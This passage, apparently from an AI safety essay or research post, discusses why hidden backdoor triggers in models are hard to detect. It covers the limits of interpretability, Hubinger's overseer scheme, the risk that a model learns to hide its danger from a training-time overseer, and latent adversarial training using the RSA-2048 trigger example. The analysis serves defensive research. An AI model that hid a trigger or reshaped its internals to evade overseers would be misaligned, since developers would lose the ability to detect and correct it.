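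Inspecting a model's internals can also miss a trigger, because a network can implement the same check in many ways, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general. Hubinger's scheme builds the overseer from the model, so a flaw in the model may also corrupt the oversight. He suggests using as overseer an earlier version that the developers already trust, which works only if they catch each problem before it can mislead that version.

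Even good tools may stop working once training relies on them, because a model can reduce the penalty either by becoming safe or by changing its internals so that the overseer no longer recognises the danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore advises developers who want to inspect a model's activations after training to consider withholding the same tools from the judge used during training. That would protect the final inspection, but it would also remove the information that the relaxed search needs. The paper also doubts that adversarial training on concrete inputs can "bottom out" in a robust model, since it may only fix one easily discovered kind of attack after another.

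Latent adversarial training is the closest method to this proposal that researchers have tried, although it doesn't use descriptions or an overseer's probabilities. In the RSA-2048 example, the attacker could trigger the bad behaviour without knowing the factors by changing the activation that records whether the check succeeded. As with perturbed embeddings, it is hard to choose how large a change to allow, because a change large enough to activate a well-hidden trigger could make even a safe model misbehave. Training would then penalise harmless abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent will do.
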